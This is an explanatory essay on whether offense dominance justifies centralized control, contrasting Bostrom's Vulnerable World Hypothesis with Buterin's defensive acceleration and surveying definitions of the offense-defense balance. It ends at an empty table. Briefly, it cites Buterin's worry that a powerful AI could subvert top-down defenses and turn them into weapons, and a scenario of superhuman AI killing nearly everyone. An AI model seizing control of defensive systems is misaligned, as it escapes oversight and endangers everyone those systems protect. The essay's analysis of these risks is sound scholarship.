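# Offense Dominance and the Choice Between Centralized and Pluralistic Civilizational Security

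## The argument that links offense dominance to central control

The offense-defense balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or survive the attack. Scholars of war have long applied the idea to armies and borders, and some writers now apply it to civilization as a whole because new technology may enable many more people to cause mass destruction. If destruction becomes much easier than protection, it can seem that somebody must be able to watch and stop everyone, whereas easier protection might let many independent powers coexist without central control. Nick Bostrom is the main representative of the first line of thought and Vitalik Buterin of the second, though they disagree less directly than it first appears.

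In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated, unless the world goes far beyond its present capacity for policing and for cooperation between states. He treats this as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The remedy he describes starts with preventive policing, meaning surveillance and interception good enough to stop a gravely illegal act before anyone carries it out. It also requires global governance that can hold states to agreements even against their vital security interests. Bostrom lists serious dangers in both and leaves open whether anyone should build them.

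Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a program of speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. It grew out of "My techno-optimism", an essay that Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone, addresses Bostrom's hypothesis directly. He objects that discussions of the hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a hegemon with universal surveillance, and he would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the same aim as "sanctuary technology", systems that give people safety and coordination without taking away their freedom.

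### The basic terms

Offense dominance means that the balance between attack and defense clearly favors the attacker. For example, anyone can break a shop window with a stone in a second, but a shopkeeper who wants to rule that out must pay for shutters or a guard. Defense dominance is the reverse, as with a password, where each extra random letter takes the owner a moment to type but multiplies by twenty-six the number of guesses an attacker may need. "Favors" could mean cheaper, quicker or more likely to succeed, and the same weapon can favor the attacker under one definition and the defender under another, but the rough sense is enough to state the argument.

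*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a single moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Its inhabitants may disagree and compete as freely as the citizens of a liberal democracy, as long as none of them can overturn the highest-level agency. In a pluralistic order, many independent powers protect themselves and one another, and none can command the rest.

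The balance between offense and defense may shift as a civilization approaches technological maturity, the state in which capabilities are close to the physically feasible maximum. Buterin argues that if only attackers have a superhuman tool for finding software flaws, they will find many, but once everyone has the tool, developers will use it to fix flaws before releasing their code. He therefore expects cybersecurity to end up strongly favoring defense, though he admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view. Bostrom raises the possibility that destruction keeps its advantage in some fields even at maturity. That would require permanent security arrangements, whereas luck and temporary measures might get a civilization through an attacker advantage that doesn't last.

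### Two conditionals

The argument that runs through this debate comes down to a pair of if-then statements:

1. If offense dominates, only central control is safe.
2. If defense dominates, pluralism is safe, and freer than central control.

If defenders cannot stop an attack once it has begun, safety depends on preventing anyone from starting one. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would act to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is eight thousand people. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not survive, so the police would have to find practically all of them in advance. A single state that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed.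 On this reasoning, pluralism fails because it allows such gaps, and someone must be able to compel states to close them.

Under defense dominance, the eight thousand still exist, but their attacks mostly fail. A town with filtered air and rapid tests for new viruses has less need to know what people in other countries are making. Each community can protect itself without authority over its neighbors, and nobody has to build a universal surveillance system that a later ruler could misuse.

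Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) comes close to stating both halves of the argument. He writes that decentralized, democratic and liberal structures thrive best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. But this is a prediction about who will end up in charge, whereas the first conditional is a claim about what would keep people safe. Buterin more or less accepts the prediction and rejects the claim. He fears that in an offense-dominant world somebody will pose as a protector and then stay in power. He proposes shifting the balance toward defense, so that the first conditional's premise no longer holds.

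Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the weapons they protect against. He doubts that this is enough when protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or when offense keeps the advantage even after both technologies mature. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far anyone can shift the balance between offense and defense.

### The hidden premises

Both conditionals sound like common sense, but they depend on unstated assumptions. The first holds only if attackers cannot be deterred and the center is itself safe. The second holds only if defense protects the right people and they can afford it. Both also depend on there being a single offense-defense balance that people can know in time to act.

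The balance between offense and defense may differ by domain, though the argument assumes a single balance. Bostrom suspects that protection against nuclear explosions may never be possible. Buterin expects secure software, and thinks that cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immune defenses could together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. All of this could be true at once. Offense would then dominate in one domain and defense in others, so the claims that offense dominance requires central control and that defense dominance favors pluralism would support opposite constitutions for the same world.

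Shop windows are easy to break, but most stay intact because few passers-by want to break one and those who do risk arrest. Similarly, easy attack leads to ruin only if enough capable attackers do not care what happens to them afterwards. Bostrom thinks enough such attackers exist for sufficiently destructive technologies, so deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. His argument is persuasive for a weapon that a lone individual can make, but weaker for weapons that only states can build, since there are few states and most have a great deal to lose. However, Bostrom also describes cases in which fear of the other side's first strike gives ordinary governments a reason to attack. Buterin points to another kind of deterrence, in which an attacker who already holds a powerful position may not risk it on an attack that is likely to fail at least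 partly. Defenses can deter such an attacker even if they are not good enough to win.

The word "only" tends to conceal the premise that a world of one power is less dangerous than a world of many. Offense dominance may show that a world of many powers is dangerous without establishing that premise, as Bostrom concedes in both works. When one state goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but a bad singleton has no outside from which such help could come. Buterin's *d/acc* goes further and argues that the center is often itself the source of the risk. His evidence is the Covid pandemic, which government-funded research may have caused, and in which the World Health Organization was years late in acknowledging that the disease was airborne. This support is modest because the first example is unproven and both concern ordinary agencies in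 a world of many states. They show that authorities blunder, but not whether a world authority would blunder more. Buterin's worry in *My response to AI 2027*, that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and turn them into weapons, bears more directly on the premise. The more capable those defenses are, the more power an AI would gain by capturing them.

Defensive technology can protect rulers from their own people. A castle wall, for example, kept a lord safe from his peasants as well as from other lords. Buterin recognizes this and wants defense as in Switzerland or in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where peoples long lived out of reach of states, and expressly not as in medieval feudalism. Bostrom notes that better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. A reader's comment on the essay *the technology of liberalism* claims that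 the strong can always hurt the weak somehow, but can do so with impunity only if the weak cannot hurt them back. The commenter does not support this claim and overlooks the harm that the weak do to one another with the same weapons. Still, if the claim is even partly right, then under the second conditional a society could be "safe" without being "freer."

A defense can work and still be too expensive to keep up. Bostrom accounts for this when he says that the vulnerability created by easily made nuclear bombs would end once it became "reasonably affordable" to stop explosions from causing unacceptable damage. He also observes that arms races are costly even when no war follows. Even in a world where defenders nearly always win, every power might therefore spend much of its income on defense. Households also can't each buy their own safety. Buterin accepts that saving more than a small community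 of hobbyists would take collective measures.

Timing is the last of the six. Bostrom argues that, in an unfavorable case, controls could have to be working within hours or days of the discovery of a dangerous technique, while a reliable surveillance system takes many years to build. Proof of offense dominance may come only with the disaster itself, but building the system early means accepting the danger of tyranny to guard against a threat that may never appear. Defensive technologies such as filters and secure computers also help only those who installed them before the attack, which is one reason Buterin favors slowing down superintelligent AI.

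### Cruxes, and disagreements about values

Facts about the balance could settle the dispute only if the balance is a crux. Bensinger, Arnold and gjm call one belief a crux for another if changing your mind about the first would also change your mind a lot about the second. For example, a crux for "it's raining" might be "I am outdoors and can see and feel water falling on me".

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people who disagree to look for a "double crux", a statement on which both of their conclusions depend. Suppose one person thinks that pupils should wear uniforms (call this A) and another disagrees. The double crux B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Both people would accept A if B is true and reject A if B is false. Once they have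 found B, they can look at what happens in schools instead of repeating their conclusions.

The two conditionals have the same form. If B is "offense dominates at technological maturity" and A is "civilization needs central control", a dispute about world government becomes a question for biologists and engineers, which is a large part of the argument's appeal. The hidden premises complicate this. CFAR allows that a person may have several co-cruxes at once, and *A taxonomy of Cruxes* distinguishes cruxes that are single propositions from those that join several with "and" or "or". For someone who accepts central control on Bostrom's grounds, the crux is probably the conjunction that offense dominates, the attackers cannot be deterred, and the center is tolerably safe. Evidence about the offense-defense balance alone could then defeat this case for central control, but could not establish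 it. Bostrom himself would not switch sides on a single finding, because he holds that the reason for stronger policing and governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

People who agreed on all the facts, including the balance between offense and defense, could still disagree about central control. Bostrom plays this down. He supposes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would favor a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. He is probably right, but "truly necessary" leaves out the uncertainty people would face when choosing. To use invented numbers, two people might both put the chance that pluralism ends in devastation at 10 per cent, and the chance that a world authority becomes a permanent tyranny at 5 per cent. If one of them thinks the two outcomes equally bad,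 that person should prefer the authority, while the other should prefer pluralism if they think permanent tyranny is three times as bad, because three times 5 is more than 10. Attitudes to risk can also divide people, as when one cares about the average outcome and another wants above all to rule out the worst.

Buterin says he wants to preserve human agency, by which he means freedom from interference by other people, governments or machines, together with the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. A person who cares that much about agency will demand more proof before giving it up. But stubborn disagreement can also come from beliefs about facts. CFAR advises people to spend time "inhabiting" both answers to a supposed crux and to notice any hesitation. A defender of pluralism who tries this, grants that offense dominates and still refuses a world authority may be putting liberty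 first, or may believe that such an authority would fail or turn on its subjects. The second reason is a factual belief, just like a belief about the balance between offense and defense.

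## Rival definitions of offense dominance

Testing the two conditionals requires an exact definition of offense dominance, and writers use at least five. They define it by how easy it is to conquer a country, how much an attack costs compared with the defense against it, how much a side gains by striking first, how few people can cause a catastrophe, or how the odds change as both sides spend more. Most of these definitions come from the study of war between states, and some are a poor fit for a lone attacker with a pathogen.

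### Conquest and cost

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition in 1978. Offense has the advantage, he wrote, when it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis wanted to explain the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and provoke them to arm. Even a state that wants only safety may do best by attacking if conquest is easy, and its neighbors know this. If conquest is hard, each state can fortify its own border without alarming the others, so many can be safe at once. The claim that defense dominance makes pluralism safe derives from this reasoning.

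Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes measuring the ease of conquest either by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. He adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that offense is easier than usual. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, would reserve "dominance" for a very large advantage, because the balance is a matter of degree. The threshold matters because most states could still hold off an attacker of their own size in a period that Van Evera calls offense-dominant, so offense dominance in his sense does not by itself imply that the world needs a central authority.

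Van Evera argues that easy conquest creates ten dangers. An obvious one is opportunistic expansion. Less obviously, states become more secretive, and they trust agreements less because an opponent could turn a small violation into a decisive advantage. Checking that others comply therefore becomes both more necessary and more difficult. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that states will agree to strict common controls once offense dominates, because on Van Evera's account that is when agreement would be hardest.

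Definitions based on conquest are a poor fit for sabotage or epidemics, in which nobody takes land. A cost ratio is easier to adapt. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defenses that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3:1 and favors defense. If the attacker needs $1 million to overcome defenses that cost $2 million, the ratio is 1:2 and favors offense. The ratio can cover other kinds of conflict if taking territory is replaced with another goal, such as stealing a file or sinking a ship.

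The ratio therefore depends on the attacker's goal as much as on the weapon. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct describes a hypothetical mountainous country in which an invader would have to outspend the defender 3:1 to seize half the territory. Seizing all of it might require a ratio of only 1:1, because the country's small population would have to spread itself too thin. Circumstances matter too. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann to Taiwan's use of drones. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an attacker and complicating its supply lines, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its military doctrine.

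People who agree on the facts about nuclear missiles can still disagree about whether the missiles make offense dominant, depending on which definition they use. Offense dominates if the attacker's goal is to destroy a city, since no defender can count on stopping every missile at a tolerable cost. But the same missiles favor the defender if the goal is to conquer a country, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack can destroy whoever tries to conquer it. Lynn-Jones reports that most proponents of offense-defense theory regard nuclear weapons as a large shift toward defense, and he calls them probably the nearest thing to real defense dominance.

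Even this case gives the theory mixed support. As the theory predicts, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in the Cold War. But they also engaged in a vigorous arms race, which Lynn-Jones thinks should have been unnecessary in a defense-dominant world, and wars involving smaller states were frequent.

### The advantage of striking first

Jervis also asked whether a state does better to attack or to wait, given the forces it already has. Glaser and Kaufmann treat this first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Suppose two states can each repel an invasion at little expense, but both keep their few missiles in unprotected silos. The cost of conquest favors defense, yet whichever state fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, and in a crisis both may feel that waiting is too dangerous. Moving the missiles to submarines would remove most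 of the pressure to fire first, although neither state would be any better at stopping a missile in flight.

The ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first are nonetheless connected. Van Evera considers a surprise attack that reverses the ratio of forces between two states, so that the side with half as many troops as its rival ends up with twice as many. If conquest requires three times the defender's forces, the reversal changes little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If conquest requires only one and a half times the defender's forces, the side that was open to conquest can now conquer its rival. Striking first is therefore more valuable when conquest is easier, which helps explain why some authors conflate the two.

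### How few people it takes

A cost ratio compares two opponents, but Bostrom's case for preventive policing depends on how many potential opponents there are. The relevant measure is the size of the smallest group that could cause a catastrophe with means it could realistically obtain. Applying this measure requires setting a threshold, say a million deaths, and estimating how many people it would take to reach it, and what skills and equipment they would need.

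The number of people needed to build a weapon can fall while the cost ratio stays the same, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs. The explosion is no larger than that of a real bomb, and the target is no better protected, but an individual can do what used to require a state. Conversely, if a weapon required an organization of ten thousand people, an apocalyptic residual of one in a million, or eight thousand people worldwide, could not build it even if they all found one another.

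A defense can also stop nearly every attack and still fail by this measure. Suppose that each of those eight thousand people makes one attempt to destroy a city, and that the defense stops 999 attempts in every 1,000. On average, eight cities are lost. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the odds that each succeeds. The losses would be the same even if attackers had to spend ten times as much as the defender per attempt, which would count as strong defense dominance by the cost ratio. First-strike advantage hardly applies to a lone terrorist, who has no arsenal for others to destroy and no position to defend.

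### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. An earlier definition by Lynn-Jones implied that it stays the same, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. But the balance can change. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the German invasion of France in 1940 is a real case. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, and cost seems to have been a significant reason. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defense would plausibly have done better.

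They write the expected success of an attack as

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S measures success. Economists call F a contest success function. From it one can read two versions of the balance:

- **Ratio for success** is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. Because the defender's investment is on top, a larger number means an easier attack, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio.
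- **Success from a ratio** is how well the attacker does when the two investments stand in a fixed proportion, such as one to one.

Either may rise or fall as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points and sends as many troops to each as can usefully fight there. Defenders have a local advantage, so to break through at a point, the attacker must lose a multiple of the number of defenders there. In one version there are ten points, the attacker loses two units of force for every defending unit, and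 at most one unit can fight at each point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units, and gets 0.8 through.

When each side has two units, the attacker strikes at two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With three units each, 1.2 units again get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to use up even the densest possible attack. The attacker is still as good at finding weak points, but none is weak enough to exploit.

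The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of these features. The Allies deceived the German army about where they would land, which forced it to spread out. Congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were landing nearly as many troops there as they usefully could. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that with far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have held every beach where they thought a landing plausible. With far fewer, the Allies might have landed too small a force to achieve anything inland.

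Software flaws follow a similar curve for essentially the same reason. A zero day is a vulnerability that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that a system has ten flaws and that each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. If both spend E units, the attacker finds E flaws, of which the defender has missed a share of (10 − E)/10, so the expected number of zero days is

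E × (10 − E)/10

for any effort up to ten. This gives 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort, 2.5 at five units and none at ten. When both search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, and the attacker profits from the difference. When both search thoroughly, the defender has found nearly everything the attacker finds.

A plausible mechanism therefore supports Buterin's expectation that better tools for finding flaws will end up favoring defense. But the model assumes a fixed stock of flaws, whereas programmers keep adding new ones. So Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defense would benefit decisively in the long run if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar tools and therefore find the same flaws. We can't infer from either condition how long attackers will keep the advantage before the peak.

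The two models share four features, which together are enough to produce the curve. A fully defended point is safe. With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps. An attack succeeds to some degree if it gets through at least one gap and fails otherwise. Whether the balance ever turns toward defense depends mostly on saturation, meaning whether the defender can cover every point.

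In missile defense it probably cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires D interceptors, divided evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor hits its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With one interceptor for each missile, the exponent stays at 1 and the number of hits grows in proportion to A. With invented values of 80 per cent for P and 50 per cent for Q, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Only a virtual wall of interceptors could reverse this trend, and interceptors packed that tightly would obstruct and destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that more missiles on both sides probably favor the attacker at every level.

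Drone swarms look similar to missiles, since each defending drone must destroy an attacking drone before it reaches the target. But drones can hover, coordinate their movements closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a dense screen of drones around a target is more feasible than one of missiles. Larger swarms would at first help attackers and might later help defenders, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call plausible but far from certain. The outcome also depends on whether drones are the main defense against other drones, since guns may turn out to be more important.

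For pathogens, which matter most to Bostrom's argument, they leave the question to future work. Saturation would presumably mean getting filters, tests and vaccines to nearly everybody, and a partial effort might resemble the half-built wall. If so, the attackers' advantage today would be little evidence about who would have the advantage in a richer world where defenders had spent a hundred times as much. The models don't imply that this spending must work, though, since it doesn't in missile defense.

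### A worked example with three countries

Every measure so far takes it for granted who attacks and who defends. For lone-wolf terrorism that is reasonable, but rival states can each attack the other, and each direction has its own balance. The Course Correct illustrates this with three invented countries. When Countryland attacks the mountainous Nationplace, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3:1, which favors defense. When Nationplace, whose army specializes in attack, invades the exposed Countryland, the ratio is 1:6, which strongly favors offense. The essay multiplies the two into a compound balance, a measure for which it cites Glaser and Kaufmann:

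3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The product is easier to understand in terms of what each country gets for a dollar. A dollar Countryland spends on attack offsets about 33 cents of Nationplace's defense, while a dollar it spends on defense offsets only about 17 cents of Nationplace's attack. For Nationplace, a dollar of attack offsets $6 of defense, and a dollar of defense offsets $3 of attack. Nationplace gets far more for each dollar, but for both countries a dollar offsets twice as much when spent on attack as when spent on defense. This is the compound balance of 1:2, and it is the basis for the essay's conclusion that both have an incentive to attack.

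That incentive may be weak. Countryland would still have to outspend Nationplace three to one for an invasion to succeed, and the dollar comparison leaves out what either country would gain or lose from war. According to the essay, game theory and context decide who strikes first. The compound figure does show that a country's strong defenses don't make a conflict defensive if its rival is sufficiently exposed.

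Countryland now spends billions on walls along its borders, and the cost of invading it rises until the ratio is 1:1. The compound balance with Nationplace becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, and both countries do better to invest in defense. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled highly transmissible biological weapons. It had never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people, whom it could not afford to protect. The walls greatly reduce that risk. Suppose that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50. The essay combines the two conflicts by taking a geometric mean, the square root of the product:

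√(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or roughly 1:4

By this rule the whole system is offense-dominant, although Countryland has only built walls.

Whether the system counts as offense-dominant depends on the rule used to combine the ratios. The ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which would make the system defense-dominant. If the same ratios are written with the defender's cost first, they become 1/3 and 50, and their average of about 25 makes the system heavily offense-dominant. The geometric mean gives the same answer either way, but it treats a border war and a plague as equally important, and it leaves out the third pair, Nationplace and Stateground. The essay calls the right rule an open question and suggests alternatives, such as weighting conflicts by the harm they would do or looking for any conflict that crosses a danger threshold. A threshold seems better suited to catastrophes, because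 a safe border with one neighbor doesn't protect people from another's disease. Combining the balances of different technologies raises the same problem on a larger scale.

The walls example also depends on specific assumptions. A wall that stops tanks may not stop a virus, and the essay concedes that the problem might disappear if many people still moved between the two countries, or if Countryland made Stateground an ally. The example shows that a defensive measure can make some other attack more attractive, but because its three countries are imaginary, it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

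### Objections from political science

Critics have long argued that nobody can reliably sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. A tank can lead an invasion or help to repel one. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed. Lynn-Jones cites river-bridging equipment as a rare clear case, because its main use is to get an army across rivers inside enemy territory. He replies to the critics that the theory doesn't require such a classification, only a judgment about whether the technology available at a given time makes attack easy or hard overall. That reply may be enough for explaining wars, but it is less useful for making policy, where the objection still has force because both arms control and defensive acceleration require choosing particular technologies to restrain or promote.

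Van Evera includes both military and political factors in the offense-defense balance: technology, doctrine, troop positions, natural barriers, the popularity of governments, alliances, and whether neutral states side with the stronger or the weaker party. This gives a fuller explanation of war, but Lynn-Jones objects that it mixes conditions that affect every state, such as technology, with conditions specific to one, such as a mountain range. The political scientist Richard Betts calls the result a "bloated concept". As the definition takes in more causes of easy conquest, the prediction that war is more likely when conquest is easy comes closer to a tautology.

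The military analyst Stephen Biddle emphasizes how armies use their forces. Lynn-Jones notes that if such skill matters most, one can measure the balance only between a particular pair of states, and a single figure for a whole era makes no sense. Biddle is also among the scholars who tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars and found that they failed. The doubt about a single figure also applies outside war. Laboratory equipment that is useless to one group may be deadly in the hands of another, and a new vaccine protects few people if the health service can't distribute it.

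Leaders also misjudge the balance. Before the First World War, many expected quick, decisive victories, although machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage toward defense. Van Evera concludes that offense dominance is more often imagined than real, and that perceived offense dominance has had even larger effects than actual offense dominance, because states act on what they believe. This is a reason for caution about the first conditional, since a mistaken belief in offense dominance could lead people to create a world authority that they didn't need and might be unable to remove.

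The political scientist James Fearon has questioned whether easy conquest makes war more likely, because leaders might be more careful if their state could lose everything in a defeat. Van Evera finds the logic sound but knows of very few leaders who reasoned this way. Even if Fearon is right about governments, his argument does not apply to people who would welcome the destruction.

Lynn-Jones describes how one might measure the offense-defense balance. Every year, the US Army could give one commander a fixed sum to buy weapons and troops and defend a position at its training center in California. An attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded in, say, 90 per cent of trials. The attacker's budget divided by the defender's would be that year's balance. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, like the basket of goods behind an inflation index, but it would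 show trends. Organizations could run similar contests in cybersecurity. For an engineered pandemic they would have to rely on simulations, which would depend on disputed assumptions about spread and response.

These objections are strongest against claims about small shifts, such as the claim that a new drone or software tool favors defense. Lynn-Jones suspects that the balance may matter only when one side has a very large advantage. Bostrom's imagined weapons would give attackers such an advantage. If almost anyone could make a city-destroying weapon at home, neither mountains nor well-trained troops would make much difference. The concept is clear enough for such weapons, but it is uncertain whether they will ever exist.

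### Each definition and its remedy

The choice of definition also affects which remedies people propose. Those who define offense dominance as easy conquest may want to limit the weapons that invaders need, while those who define it by the danger from very small groups may favor preventive policing. A remedy under one definition can worsen the problem under another. Better missile defense improves the cost ratio for its owner, but it may leave a rival unable to retaliate and so give that rival a reason to strike early. The Course Correct cites anti-ballistic missiles as a defensive technology that can be very destabilizing for strategic reasons.

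| Definition | When offense has the advantage | Verdict on nuclear missiles | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of conquest | Taking another country's land is easier than holding one's own | Defense-dominant between states that can retaliate | Arms control on weapons useful for invasion; defensive alliances |
| Cost ratio | Overcoming a defense costs less than providing it | Offense-dominant if the goal is to destroy a city | Research into cheaper defenses |
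| First-strike advantage | Attacking first is better than waiting | Depends on whether the missiles can survive an attack | Secure retaliation, for example from submarines |
| Smallest capable group | A few people can cause a catastrophe | Little danger from individuals while only states can build them | Preventive policing; control of materials and equipment |
| Change with investment | Attackers gain as both sides spend more | Offense gains as numbers grow, unless interceptors can form a wall | More defensive spending where full coverage is feasible; limits on numbers where it is not |

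## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's case for stronger policing depends mainly on how few people it takes to cause a catastrophe, but his hypothesis also covers disasters that involve no attacker. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn holds a black one and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

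### Easy nukes

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to make one, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

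Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the American government and it closed every physics department, the unemployed physicists would speculate about the reason, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. A ban on glass would leave broken panes scattered across the landscape for years. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with harsh penalties for anyone who keeps the materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once the survivors relearn how to make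 glass.

Physics doesn't work this way, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. Individuals can't build nuclear weapons because the material is scarce. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy the weapons release is not what makes them expensive. Electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, and a large American bomb costs only about $8,000 per kilotonne.

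Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants never see a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sands and burned everything in its path. The inhabitants would find this implausible until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and by then almost anyone could light it. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but not how likely this is on Earth.

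### The premises and the threshold

The hypothesis concerns a world in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
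3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

An argument for central control then needs four premises: (1) the urn contains a black ball; (2) continued technological development will reach it; (3) civilization will then almost certainly be devastated if it is still in the default condition; and (4) only stronger policing and global governance offer a general way out. The first three make up the hypothesis, and Bostrom leaves open whether it is true. He argues at length only for the fourth.

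Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. For comparison, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. One can therefore accept his hypothesis and still think humanity would very probably survive.

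### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still meet this definition. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

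In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines and each nuclear explosion disabled other warheads over a much wider area. Neither superpower could have counted on retaliating, so either might have started a war out of fear alone. Greed could also lead to war if, for example, new technology made conquered land and raw materials far more valuable.

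In Type 2b, a great many actors each do slight damage. In Bostrom's example, greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No driver or farmer intends this warming or could cause it alone.

Type 0 is an accident that even well-meaning and well-coordinated people would cause because they had misjudged the risk. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If those calculations had been wrong instead, all life might have ended. Even this is not a pure Type-0 case, since the scientists' leaders might have accepted a known 1 per cent risk for fear of a German bomb, and the problem would then have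 been rivalry rather than bad luck. Bostrom's cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter", though analysts give this a negligible chance.

| Type | Who causes the damage | Is it offense dominance? | Main remedy on Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|---|
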